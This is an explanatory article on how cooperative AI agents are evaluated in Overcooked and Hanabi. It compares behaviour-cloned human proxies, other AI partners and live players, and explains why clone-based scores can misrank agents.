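# Evaluating cooperative AI with behaviour-cloned partners, other AI agents and live human players

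## What is being measured when a cooperative agent is evaluated?

Cooperative AI is the study of AI agents that work with others towards a shared goal. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Many researchers in the field want agents that can work with people, including strangers. They usually test such an agent by having it play with a model trained to imitate people, with other AI agents, or with live human players. Tests with models and AI agents cost little, and a researcher can repeat the same test a thousand times. Tests with people cost much more, and the players learn as they play and differ from one another. The practical question is how closely results with models and AI agents match results with people, especially on which of several agents is best.

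Most of the evidence comes from the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. Both measure teamwork with a single score, which makes it easy to forget that the score describes the agent and its particular partners together.

### One score for two players

Overcooked and Hanabi are shared-reward games (common-payoff games in game theory), meaning that both players always receive the same reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, write this as w₁(a₁, a₂) = w₂(a₁, a₂) for every pair of actions a₁ and a₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two players' rewards. The total shared reward at the end of a game is the team score.

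The ego agent is the agent under evaluation, and the partner is whoever plays with it, which can be a person, an imitation of a person or another AI agent. Each player follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of every possible action in every situation. Scores vary from game to game because policies can choose actions at random and, in Hanabi, because the deck is shuffled, so a single game gives little evidence of how well two policies play together. The useful measure is the expected team score, written J(ego, partner), which is the average over very many games with the same two policies.

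J belongs to a pair, and an agent has no J of its own. What a designer wants is an average of J over the people the agent will meet:

V(ego) = average of J(ego, h), with each person h drawn from the population P

P is unknown. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write down this same objective and note that in practice researchers construct or learn a substitute for P and average over that. They are discussing training, but every evaluation also replaces P with some other population of partners and computes the same average over it.

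Changing the mix of partners can change which agent looks better, even if the agents themselves stay the same. Suppose agent A scores 200 with quick partners and 40 with slow ones, while agent B scores 130 with both. A averages 168 and beats B if four fifths of the partners are quick, but averages 88 and loses if only three tenths are.

### A partner's mistake

This matters less in chess or Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using two small game trees. In both, the AI agent moves left or right and then the human does.

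The competitive tree is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent assumes the human will make the move that is worst for it, so it goes right, which guarantees it 3. The human then errs, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent goes left because both players can get 8 if the human replies correctly. The human errs again, and both get 1, the worst result on the tree.

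In a zero-sum game, a plan that assumes a perfect opponent is safe because any mistake the opponent makes helps the planner, but a plan that assumes a perfect teammate has no such protection. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *The Hanabi Challenge* that an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game comes with a guarantee against any opponent, whereas the value of a policy in a cooperative game depends critically on what the teammates do.

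### Conventions

Mistakes are only half of the trouble, since two flawless players can also fail together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) has the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Cut down to two choices, with 1 point for passing safely and 0 for a crash, the game looks like this:

| | Partner swerves left | Partner swerves right |
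|---|---|---|
| Ego agent swerves left | 1 | 0 |
| Ego agent swerves right | 0 | 1 |

The standard way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself. Training settles on left or right by accident, and either way the agent scores a perfect 1 with its copies. But when two agents from separate training runs are paired, they crash half the time. If nine in ten people swerve right, an agent that swerves left scores 0.1 with them and one that swerves right scores 0.9, even though both score 1 in self-play.

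"Swerve right" is a convention, one of several ways to coordinate that work only if both players follow the same one. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play always settles on one of the nine because they are worth more, so agents from separate training runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The best policy with a stranger is to pull the tenth lever, which earns 0.9 points every time if both players do it.

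Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. When Hu and colleagues introduced the term, they also required the partner to be an agent built for working with strangers. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) narrows it to partners trained with the same algorithm, and uses an older term, ad hoc teamwork, for play with unfamiliar teammates of any origin, including humans. Human partners often use specialised conventions. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that methods for zero-shot coordination in the narrow sense score well on it by avoiding such conventions, and then fail with partners who use them.

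An agent can also score poorly with a stranger because it meets situations it never saw in training, even when their conventions don't clash. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights up. Bob then has to guess the animal. Any button will do, so the players don't need to agree on one. Self-play agents still fail with strangers, because each Bob has only seen the bulbs for his own Alice's favourite button. Gessler and colleagues attribute most failures between separately trained Overcooked agents to the same cause.

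### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built their test environment as a simplified version of the commercial video game. Two cooks move around a kitchen drawn on a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for it to cook, tip it onto a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns the team 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. In the original tests, a game lasts 400 timesteps. Each cook has six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on what the cook is facing. Both players see the whole kitchen, and the only thing hidden from each is what the other intends to do.

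*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still uses all five standard layouts. Cramped Room is a small shared space where the main difficulty is avoiding collisions. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to deliver soup and the other to fetch onions, and a good pair divides the work accordingly. Coordination Ring is a loop, where Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents stick to one direction of travel for a given part of the task and keep colliding with people until the people gave way. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can reach everything, so neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is more efficient than carrying them round it.

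Scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, had their cooks make tomato soup in games of 540 timesteps and counted deliveries instead of points. Yu and colleagues added two layouts with both onion and tomato orders.

### Hanabi

Hidden information changes what coordination requires in Hanabi. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the partner's hand but never their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5.

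On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and identifies every matching card in the partner's hand. Giving a hint uses one of eight information tokens, and discarding a card restores one. If a player plays a card that does not fit its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after a player draws the last card.

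The maximum Hanabi score is 25, one point for each card in the stacks. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, and Bard et al. and Dizdarević et al. follow this rule. Much of the research before 2019 instead gave such a team credit for the cards it had already placed. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, call the two systems strict and partial scoring. A team that loses its last life after placing 20 cards gets 0 under strict scoring and 20 under partial scoring, so the choice of system can change the ranking of agents that take different amounts of risk. Hanabi scores here are strict unless otherwise noted.

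Bard and colleagues calculate that a game allows at most 29 hints, too few to reveal both the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team needs to play. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) give the example of the hint "green". The literal content, which they call grounded information, is that the card is green. If the two players have a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this".

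Fukushima and colleagues measured how much this matters among people. For each card played, they computed the exact probability that it would fail given only the literal hints and the visible cards, then compared the average with the actual failure rate. Over 9,017 plays from 425 human games on the website hanab.live, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information. The site's community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. A partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap, even without agreed conventions. In either case, an agent that reads hints literally misses much of the information its partner conveys.

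### How the competing agents learn

Later comparisons rank agents by training method. All the methods below use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise its reward. They differ mainly in the partners the agent trains with. A best response is the policy that earns the highest team score with a given partner or set of partners.

- Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself.
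- Population-based training lets a group of agents learn in pairs and regularly replaces the worst of them with altered copies of the best.
- Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), by Strouse and colleagues, trains a best response to a collection of separate self-play agents, including saved copies from early and midway through their training that stand for less skilled partners.
- Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), which Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, rewards a population for varied behaviour and then trains the ego agent most often with the members it finds hardest to work with.
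- Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), by Yu and colleagues, trains the ego agent with partners that pursue randomly chosen preferences of their own, such as a liking for particular objects or tasks.
- Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE), by Li and colleagues, keeps adding to a population a new strategy trained to do well with the partners that the population handles worst.
- Other-Play, from the lever paper, is self-play in which the two copies see interchangeable features, such as Hanabi's colours, under different random labels, so that they cannot build a convention on the labels.
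- Off-belief learning (OBL) trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed policy had made them, at first a random one, while it plans for competent play from then on; repeating the process on its own output gives higher levels that read more into a hint.
- The best response to a clone, which Carroll and colleagues introduced to Overcooked, trains the ego agent with a clone, a model that has learned from recorded games to predict a person's next action.

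Carroll and colleagues call the last method PPO_BC, Strouse and colleagues call it behavioural cloning play (BCP), and Dizdarević and colleagues call it BR-BC.

### Who stands in for the people

Kang and colleagues' test protocol is typical of current practice, and each step in it puts a different population in the place of P.

| Evaluation | Partners |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of the ego agent |
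| Cross-play | Agents from other training runs of the same method |
| Held-out cross-play | Agents from other training methods |
| Human proxy | A model trained on recorded human play |
| Live players | The people who sign up for the study |

Even the human players in the bottom row are a substitute, since those who sign up are only a sample and perhaps an unusual one. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rate human players as the most expensive option and the only one that can't be reproduced. They rate human proxies as cheaper and self-play agents as cheaper still, but fault both for having too little variety and poorly matching the partners an agent will face. Their table gives their own toolkit full marks, so the comparison isn't independent, but the complaint about variety is fair.

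Live play is online evaluation. All other evaluation is static, and it includes two different tests. In a static test with a partner, the ego agent plays whole games with a policy that the researcher fixed beforehand. In a static test on recorded data, the researcher shows the agent situations from old human games and measures how much probability it gives to the action the person took.

Dizdarević and colleagues ran both tests on the same Hanabi agents, and the tests ranked them differently. Among their two-player baselines, a clone trained on a small set of public games had the lowest prediction error, 0.86, but also the lowest team score with human proxies, 2.12 out of 25. A best response to a clone had an error of 10.82 and scored 19.41. This is probably because a prediction test always starts from a situation that human players reached, while in a real game the clone's own mistakes lead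 it into situations that its training data never covered. Three misplays also reduce the score for the whole game to zero.

A partner with a fixed policy can still react to what the ego agent does. The actions of Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies, which are clones improved by further training, depend on the history of the current game, including any surprising moves by the ego agent. Those of Carroll and colleagues' clones depend only on the current state of the kitchen. Live players adapt more than either kind of clone. In Carroll and colleagues' study, people worked out during a game that the self-play agent always took the same route with its soup, and they learned to stand somewhere else.

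### What the score is for

A researcher may want to estimate the absolute score, meaning the number of soups this agent and a typical person will deliver together. This is the most demanding use of substitute partners, because any systematic difference between them and real people directly biases the estimate.

Ranking agents requires less accuracy than predicting their scores with people. If three agents score 180, 150 and 120 with a clone and 120, 100 and 60 with people, the clone scores are all too high but still put the agents in the right order. The usual measure of agreement is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two evaluations put the agents in the same order and −1 when one order reverses the other. Strouse and colleagues relied on rankings carrying over to people when they used games with AI partners, including a clone, to choose which agents to take into their human study. Researchers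 are still setting up direct tests of whether such rankings do carry over. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a forthcoming study with human players in a spacecraft-landing game, designed so that its ranking of agents can be compared with the ranking from cross-play.

Other researchers want to find failures, which an average score can hide. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. In Cramped Room, the easiest layout, they left plates on several counters, a harmless thing for a person to do. The agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. Yet in the same layout, agents that Gessler and colleagues had trained by ordinary self-play scored almost as well with separately trained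 partners as with their own copies. An average score doesn't reflect this kind of failure if none of the test partners leaves plates on the counters.

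## How is a behaviour-cloned partner made, and how closely does it resemble a person?

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to turn recordings of people into a partner. A researcher records people playing, cuts the recordings into pairs of a situation and the action the person took in it, and trains a neural network to predict the action from the situation. In a game with a fixed list of actions, this is an ordinary classification problem, like labelling photographs. The network outputs a probability for every action, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

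L = −(1/N) · Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is one of N recorded situations, aᵢ is the action the person took in it, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the network gives to that action. An example adds 0.11 to the sum if this probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss doesn't depend on the team score. To use the trained network as a partner, the researcher gives it the current situation at every timestep and either draws an action at random according to the network's probabilities or takes the most probable one.

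### The 2019 Overcooked recipe

Carroll and colleagues hired players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of people in games of about 1,200 timesteps, three times the length of a test game. They discarded recordings that stopped early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone (220 points in Cramped Room and 150 in Coordination Ring, for example). This left 17 joint games for Asymmetric Advantages, 16 each for Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, 15 for Counter Circuit and 12 for Forced Coordination. Filtering by score makes the clone more competent, but it also removes the weakest pairs, who might be the hardest for an agent to work with.

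They then split each layout's games at random into two groups and cut every joint game into two single-player recordings, one per cook. A typical layout gives about 36,000 examples, each pairing a situation with an action, or 18,000 per group. In each group, 85% of the examples are for training and the rest for validation. From the first group they made a development clone, which anyone building an ego agent may use, for instance to train a best response. From the second they made a test clone, which the ego agents meet only in the evaluation.

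Without this division, a best response to a clone would be tested with the same clone it had trained with. Carroll and colleagues trained one agent with the test clone for comparison, and it scored higher with that clone than the best response to the development clone did. They attribute the difference to the development clone being an inaccurate model of the test clone. So two random halves of the same recordings produced partners different enough to lower an agent's score. As Carroll and colleagues also say, the two clones are still much more alike than a clone and a new person, because they share a pool of players, a filter and a network design.

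With so few examples, a network given the whole kitchen as input would probably memorise the recordings. Carroll and colleagues therefore described each situation with 64 hand-made features. Most of these give the relative positions of the other player, the closest onion, dish, soup, dispenser and serving location, and the closest pot in each of five states, from empty to ready. The rest give the cook's own position, the direction it faces and whether there are empty counters next to it. The study's reinforcement-learning agents received the full kitchen as a stack of 20 grids.

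The network is tiny, with two layers of 64 units and about 8,700 adjustable weights. In early experiments, Carroll and colleagues also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a second network to tell imitations from real recordings and trains the imitator to make that network misclassify its output. The plain clones worked better, so the researchers kept those.

The 64 features describe only the current state, so if nothing in the kitchen changes, the clone's action probabilities don't change either, and it can repeat a useless action indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues saw clones repeatedly walk into each other. They added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three or more timesteps in the same position. As far as they could tell, the rule had no other significant effect on the clone's behaviour.

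A separate experiment with a planning algorithm shows how much a clone depends on some randomness in its actions. Both clones always took the most probable action, to keep the computation manageable. A planner that used the development clone to predict the test clone then often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, and the team scored little or nothing.

The last step was choosing which clones to use. Carroll and colleagues trained five development clones and five test clones per layout, each from a different random start, and had each play 100 games with a copy of itself. They then picked one of each by hand, so that the test clone scored slightly higher than the development clone. They reasoned that a clone usually plays a little worse than the person it imitates, so the test clone, which stands in for the person, should be the better player.

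This is a sensible way to simulate the problem a developer faces. But it selects candidates by score, and the one with the right score may not be the one that plays most like a person. It also means that the researchers partly set the gap between the two clones.

On the first three layouts, most clones paired with themselves scored about as much as an average person. They scored far less on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where a good pair has to plan together to pass things across a counter. Carroll and colleagues call the development clone a very poor model of people on those two layouts. A matching score is only weak evidence that a clone resembles a person, since a pair can deliver ten soups in many ways.

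Carroll and colleagues also tested how well the clones predicted people's actions in the games that people later played with AI agents. Both clones did far better than the self-play agents. The self-play agents were easy to beat, though, because they often gave high probability to actions that people did not take.

### Ten people and a lot of standing still

Researchers still build test clones in much the same way. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reuse the 2019 recordings but train the development clone on 70% of the games and the test clone on 30%. They train the test clones on five games for each of four layouts and three games for Forced Coordination. The network again has two layers of 64 units.

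Five joint games provide some 12,000 examples, but these come from at most ten people, and the three games on Forced Coordination come from at most six. Successive timesteps of one player's game are nearly the same observation, so the number of people matters more than the number of examples. If two of the ten like leaving dishes on counters, the clone will probably do it too. Another random split of the same recordings might well produce a noticeably different partner.

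Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024) report in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* that 58% of the recorded human actions are "do nothing". They suspect that the game ran too fast for people to choose an action at every timestep, but some of the idle time must be people waiting for soup or for each other. Clones trained on these recordings stay in one place most of the time.

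This weakens prediction accuracy as a measure of resemblance, because a model that always predicts "do nothing" would be right 58% of the time. It also interferes with the rule for stuck clones. A clone that stands by a pot for five timesteps, as a person does when waiting, counts as stuck and makes a random move. Even if a clone chose "do nothing" independently with probability 0.58 each time, it would do so three times in a row about one time in five. Real pauses come in longer runs, so the rule probably applies more often than that, which would make much of the clone's behaviour after a pause random.

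Research groups have dealt with the idle clones differently. Carroll and colleagues used only the random-action rule. The PECAN paper, which introduced a later training method, kept the rule and also removed "do nothing" from the clone's options, and Mahlau and colleagues copied this setup. Without that option, the clone can never choose to stand still, which every recorded player sometimes did. Two papers can therefore both report scores with "the human proxy", trained on the same recordings, but use partners that behave quite differently.

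The game has also changed. In a newer version of the code, players can start cooking a soup before all the ingredients are in, and such a soup earns nothing. Mahlau and colleagues say that earlier versions, which don't allow this mistake, are vastly easier, and that it is hard to tell which version a given study used.

### Compounding error

A clone with a low prediction error can still be a poor partner, because its own actions determine which situations it meets next. In training, every situation comes from a game that a person was playing. Once the clone chooses the actions, a small mistake, such as putting an onion on the wrong counter, can lead to a situation that none of the recorded players ever faced. Its predictions are unreliable there, so it makes more mistakes and moves still further from the recorded situations, a process called compounding error.

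A worst case shows how quickly the cost can grow. Suppose a game has T timesteps, and the clone makes a mistake with probability ε per timestep as long as the situation is familiar. After the first mistake it never recovers, and the team loses one point in every remaining timestep. A mistake in the first timestep then costs T points, one in the second costs T − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most

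εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each timestep and, after its first mistake, loses one point per timestep for the rest of the game. Over T timesteps its expected loss is about εT²/2, which grows roughly with the square of the game's length. If the clone instead recovered at once and lost a single point per mistake, the expected loss would be only εT. With an average of one mistake per 10,000 timesteps, the expected loss in a 400-timestep game is about 8 points without recovery and 0.04 with it. In a game twice as long, it is about 31 points without recovery and 0.08 with it. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a more general result in 2010. If a clone errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher visits, and can lose at most one point per timestep, its expected loss exceeds its teacher's by at most εT².

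How close a real game comes to this limit depends on how well the clone can recover from its mistakes. Overcooked is forgiving, since a cook can pick up a misplaced onion again, and the random-action rule gets the clone out of some dead ends. The partner also matters, because the recordings contain only people playing with people. An ego agent with strange habits can take the clone into unfamiliar situations before the clone has made any mistake.

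As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording new games between people and the current ego agent and retraining the clone on them. The new recordings would include the situations that the agent creates. But each round needs new human players, which is much of the expense that a clone was supposed to save.

In Hanabi, players often cannot recover from mistakes, because a third misplay reduces the score to zero. Dizdarević and colleagues cloned players from far more data than anyone has for Overcooked, but their clones still failed often.

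### From clones to proxies in Hanabi

Dizdarević and colleagues used data from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. All the games follow the H-Group conventions, which the site's community publishes, although players combine the techniques differently depending on their strength. Teams averaged 23.09 points with two players and 22.94 with three. The researchers held out 858 two-player games and 221 three-player games for final testing, and another set of the same size for validation.

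Their clones have a memory, unlike those in Overcooked. Each network is an LSTM, which carries information from turn to turn. Dizdarević and colleagues shuffled the colours at random in every batch of training games, which teaches the network to treat the five colours alike. After each pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with itself, always taking its most probable action. The researchers kept the version with the highest average score, so, as in Overcooked, they chose their model of a person partly by its score.

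The two-player clones averaged 19 to 20 points in self-play, but lost all three lives, and so scored zero, in 11% and 18% of their games. The three-player clones, which had less than half as many games to learn from, scored zero in 76% and 66% of their self-play games.

No human team in the data scored zero, and the lowest scores are 1 with two players and 2 with three. People are unlikely to have played 147,621 games without losing any, so the data probably leave out lost games. If so, the clones had no examples of how people behave when a game is going badly enough to be lost, which is where a clone most needs examples.

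Dizdarević and colleagues then improved the clones by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone. Training starts from the clone's weights and lowers this loss:

Loss = (1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · KL(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

- L_RL is the ordinary loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm, which falls as the policy shifts towards actions that lead to higher team scores. The algorithm is independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), in which each player learns separately, treats the others as part of the game and changes its policy only a little per update.
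- π_clone and π_proxy are the probabilities that the frozen clone and the new policy give to each action after the same history of play.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum, over all actions a, of π_clone(a) · log(π_clone(a) / π_proxy(a)), and is zero only if the two policies agree exactly.
- λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. It was 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

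The divergence is asymmetrical, so its direction matters. Suppose the clone gives each of two hints a probability of one half. If the new policy shifts to 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.51. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is 1.61, and it grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero. A proxy may therefore favour one human option, but the penalty is heavy if it drops an option to which the clone gives a high probability.

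The penalty ties the proxy to the clone, which only approximates people. Where the recordings are dense, the clone's probabilities are a good summary of what people do. In the rare situations that lead to lost games, they are mostly guesses, so sensible behaviour has to come from the reward. The finished proxy probably combines human habits in ordinary play with solutions found by reinforcement learning in those rare situations.

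### How far the Hanabi checks go

The extra training nearly eliminated lost games. The scores here are averages over 5,000 games of self-play.

| Proxy | Clone's average score | Proxy's average score | Clone's zero-score games | Proxy's zero-score games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player, first | 19.6 | 22.55 | 11.42% | 0.10% |
| Two-player, second | 19.0 | 22.97 | 17.70% | 0.04% |
| Three-player, first | 5.2 | 20.88 | 75.82% | 0.34% |
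| Three-player, second | 7.3 | 21.21 | 66.02% | 0.20% |

The two-player proxies score within about half a point of the human average, and the three-player proxies score about two points below it. This makes them usable as partners, because a partner that lost two games in three would give every ego agent a very low score, and noise would hide most of the differences between agents.

A partner that plays well does not necessarily play like a person, as an experiment by Dizdarević and colleagues shows. They trained a new two-player clone, which scored 19.53 in self-play, and improved it with eight values of λ, including zero, which removes the penalty. The table shows six of the eight, with counts out of 5,000 games of self-play. The last column gives the share of human actions in the test games that the policy ranked first.

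| λ | Perfect games | Zero-score games | Human actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The policy trained without a penalty never lost a game, but it predicted only a third of human actions, compared with 67.4% for the clone it started from. It also played badly with that clone, because reinforcement learning had led it to develop its own conventions. The disappearance of zero-score games from the proxies' record therefore shows that they are robust, but not that they play like people. With a very strong penalty, the policy predicts people almost as well as the clone does but keeps some of the clone's tendency to lose. With values around 0.2, accuracy falls by a few points and the losses disappear.

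Dizdarević and colleagues used several other checks for resemblance itself. In one, they paired the proxies with the original clones, and the weaker clones scored much higher than they had with copies of themselves. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies, while a policy trained without the penalty went from 3.99 to only 6.93. The proxies have clearly kept the clones' conventions. But because the proxies were derived from the clones, this check can't detect a mistake about people that both share.

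The action test is stronger evidence because it uses real human games. Both two-player proxies gave the highest probability to the person's actual move 63% of the time, against 67% for the clones. The three-player proxies did so 43% and 44% of the time, against 51% for the clones. Several moves can be reasonable in Hanabi, so when the proxy's first choice differed from the person's move, that move often ranked just below it. With two players there are about 20 possible actions, and the person's choice was among the proxy's top two 82% of the time and its top four 95% of the time.

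We would need to know how well one strong player can predict another to tell whether 63% is close to the best possible or well short of it. The test also measures only how the proxy continues a human game, not what it does thirty turns into a game with an ego agent that plays unlike anyone on hanab.live.

Two further measures describe the style of whole games. Information per play is the average share of a played card's two attributes, colour and rank, that the player knows from hints when playing it. A player scores 1 by always knowing both attributes and 0.5 by always knowing just one. Communicativeness is the share of turns on which a player gives a hint when a token is available. Dizdarević and colleagues computed both measures from the human games and from 50,000 games that the proxies played with themselves.

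| Players | Source | Information per play | Communicativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Human games | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Two | Proxies | 0.43 and 0.44 | 0.45 and 0.48 |
| Three | Human games | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Three | Proxies | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.47 and 0.46 |

The match is close, but this is less informative than a large mismatch, which would have been a warning. Two players could hint equally often and mean different things by their hints. Averages also hide variety. If half the people hint on 30% of turns and the other half on 64%, a proxy that always hints on 47% matches the average but resembles none of them. Calculating the same two figures for an agent known to play unlike people, such as the policy without a penalty, would show how easy the test is to pass.

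Dizdarević and colleagues also annotated one proxy game move by move. Of its 66 moves, 58 (88%) followed the conventions correctly. They describe the mistakes as very human, mostly confusions between one convention and another. Some fit that description, but three of the eight came from the same player failing, on three successive turns, to play a blue 3 after receiving a hint to play it. It is harder to imagine an experienced person doing that. One game, annotated by the proxies' own developers, is too little evidence to establish whether the proxies make mistakes like a person's.

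The most convincing check would be to have people play with both the proxies and other people, then compare their scores and impressions. Dizdarević and colleagues call this the ultimate validation and leave it to future work. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the proxies play competently, use the H-Group conventions, and make roughly the choices that experienced hanab.live players make in ordinary positions. Much less can be said for an Overcooked clone trained on three games. The proxies still don't represent casual players, most of whom have never heard of the H-Group conventions.

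### Many players in one model

Each of these clones and proxies is a single policy fitted to the pooled games of many people, a limitation that more data alone will not remove. Suppose half the players in Coordination Ring always go clockwise and the other half always go anticlockwise. A clone without memory learns that both directions are equally likely and chooses again at every step, so it keeps switching direction, which none of the players did. A clone with memory can avoid this by continuing in the direction of its earlier moves, which is one advantage of the Hanabi design. But that design still has only two proxies for each number of players to represent a whole community.

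Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, tried to model the differences between players directly, using a variational autoencoder. Its encoder reads a stretch of a recorded game and compresses it into 16 numbers that summarise how the player behaves. Its decoder predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far, much as an ordinary clone does. Training rewards accurate predictions and keeps the summaries close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. A researcher can then create a new partner with a consistent style for every game by drawing 16 new numbers from that distribution and giving them to the decoder.

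On a map of playing styles, an ordinary clone covers only part of the area that human games cover, and the generative model of human players covers much more. The model's own encoder produces the map, so this is suggestive at best. A test with 80 live players gives firmer but mixed evidence. In Counter Circuit, a best response to the generative model averaged 59.7 points, against 53.5 for a best response to an ordinary clone. On a harder layout with two recipes, the best response to the generative model averaged 77.5 and the best response to the clone 85.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. A richer model also needs more data, and a few dozen recorded games may not be enough. Combining human recordings with many simulated games gave better results on both layouts.

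Liang and colleagues used this model only to train ego agents. For their automatic tests they used an ordinary clone trained on held-out games, and Zhang and colleagues used the same cloning code two years later. A generative model could in principle also serve as a test partner, simulating a different player in each game so that the evaluation covers more than one style. The researcher would then have to decide how often each style should appear. This depends on the unknown population P, which is hard to estimate from a handful of recorded games.

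## Why can a score with a fixed clone mislead?

*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) calls a clone of the 2019 Overcooked recordings a realistic approximation of human behaviour, and reports scores with it before turning to live players. How much the remaining differences between clones and people matter depends on whether they affect all agents alike. The ego agent's score with a clone has three parts:

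J(ego, clone) = V(ego) + b + e(ego)

Here V(ego) is the ego agent's average score with people, b is an error common to all agents, and e(ego) is an error specific to this one. Suppose two agents average 120 and 110 with people. A clone that adds 30 to both scores preserves their ranking. If it adds 30 to the better agent's score and 45 to the worse one's, they score 150 and 155, and the ranking reverses. This happens only when the worse agent's specific error exceeds the better agent's by more than the gap between their scores with people, so a clone is least reliable for ranking agents of similar quality.

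Few of a clone's errors affect all agents equally. A clone that stands still too much lowers every agent's score, but it lowers the score of an agent that waits for its partner to pass onions more than that of an agent that can cook alone.

### People learn the agent's habits

In Carroll and colleagues' study, agents trained by self-play or population-based training followed a rigid soup route in Cramped Room. They went right and then down even when a person blocked the top right corner, although going down first would have avoided the person. People learned to keep clear of the route, but a memoryless clone in the same situation is as likely to step into that corner at the end of a game as at the start.

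A partner who adapts helps an agent with a rigid habit more than an agent that already fits in with its partner. Carroll and colleagues speculate that this is why the best response to a clone had a smaller advantage over the self-play agents with people than with the test clone. This is plausible, but the best response had also trained with a clone much like the test clone, which may have inflated its score in simulation. Either effect would make the advantage smaller with people. Repeated games with the same agent on the same layout would help to separate the two effects, because adaptation should make scores rise from game to game.

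Liang and colleagues point out that people also sometimes compensate for a bad partner by completing the task themselves, which narrows the gap between agents. In most layouts, a person whose partner stands in a corner can fetch onions, cook and deliver alone. A clone's training data contains few examples of this, because both players in a pair usually worked.

A live study captures more of this adaptation when people spend longer with each agent. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play 200 timesteps with each agent, half the length of a standard game. Yu and colleagues let people try four agents for as long as they liked and then play six scored games with each. *CooT* (2025) tests an agent that itself adjusts from round to round. Its 36 participants played 32 rounds each, spread over four agents. A short study mostly measures first encounters, so it misses some of the adaptation that a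 test with a fixed clone also misses.

### How adaptation can reverse a ranking

An invented game shows how the length of a study can decide which agent wins. In each of ten rounds, two players each follow one of two conventions, scoring 10 points together if their conventions match and nothing if they don't. A rigid agent always follows the same convention, and a clone matches it half the time, so the pair scores 50 points on average. A flexible agent scores 7 points per round with any partner, or 70 in total. The flexible agent therefore ranks first when tested with the clone.

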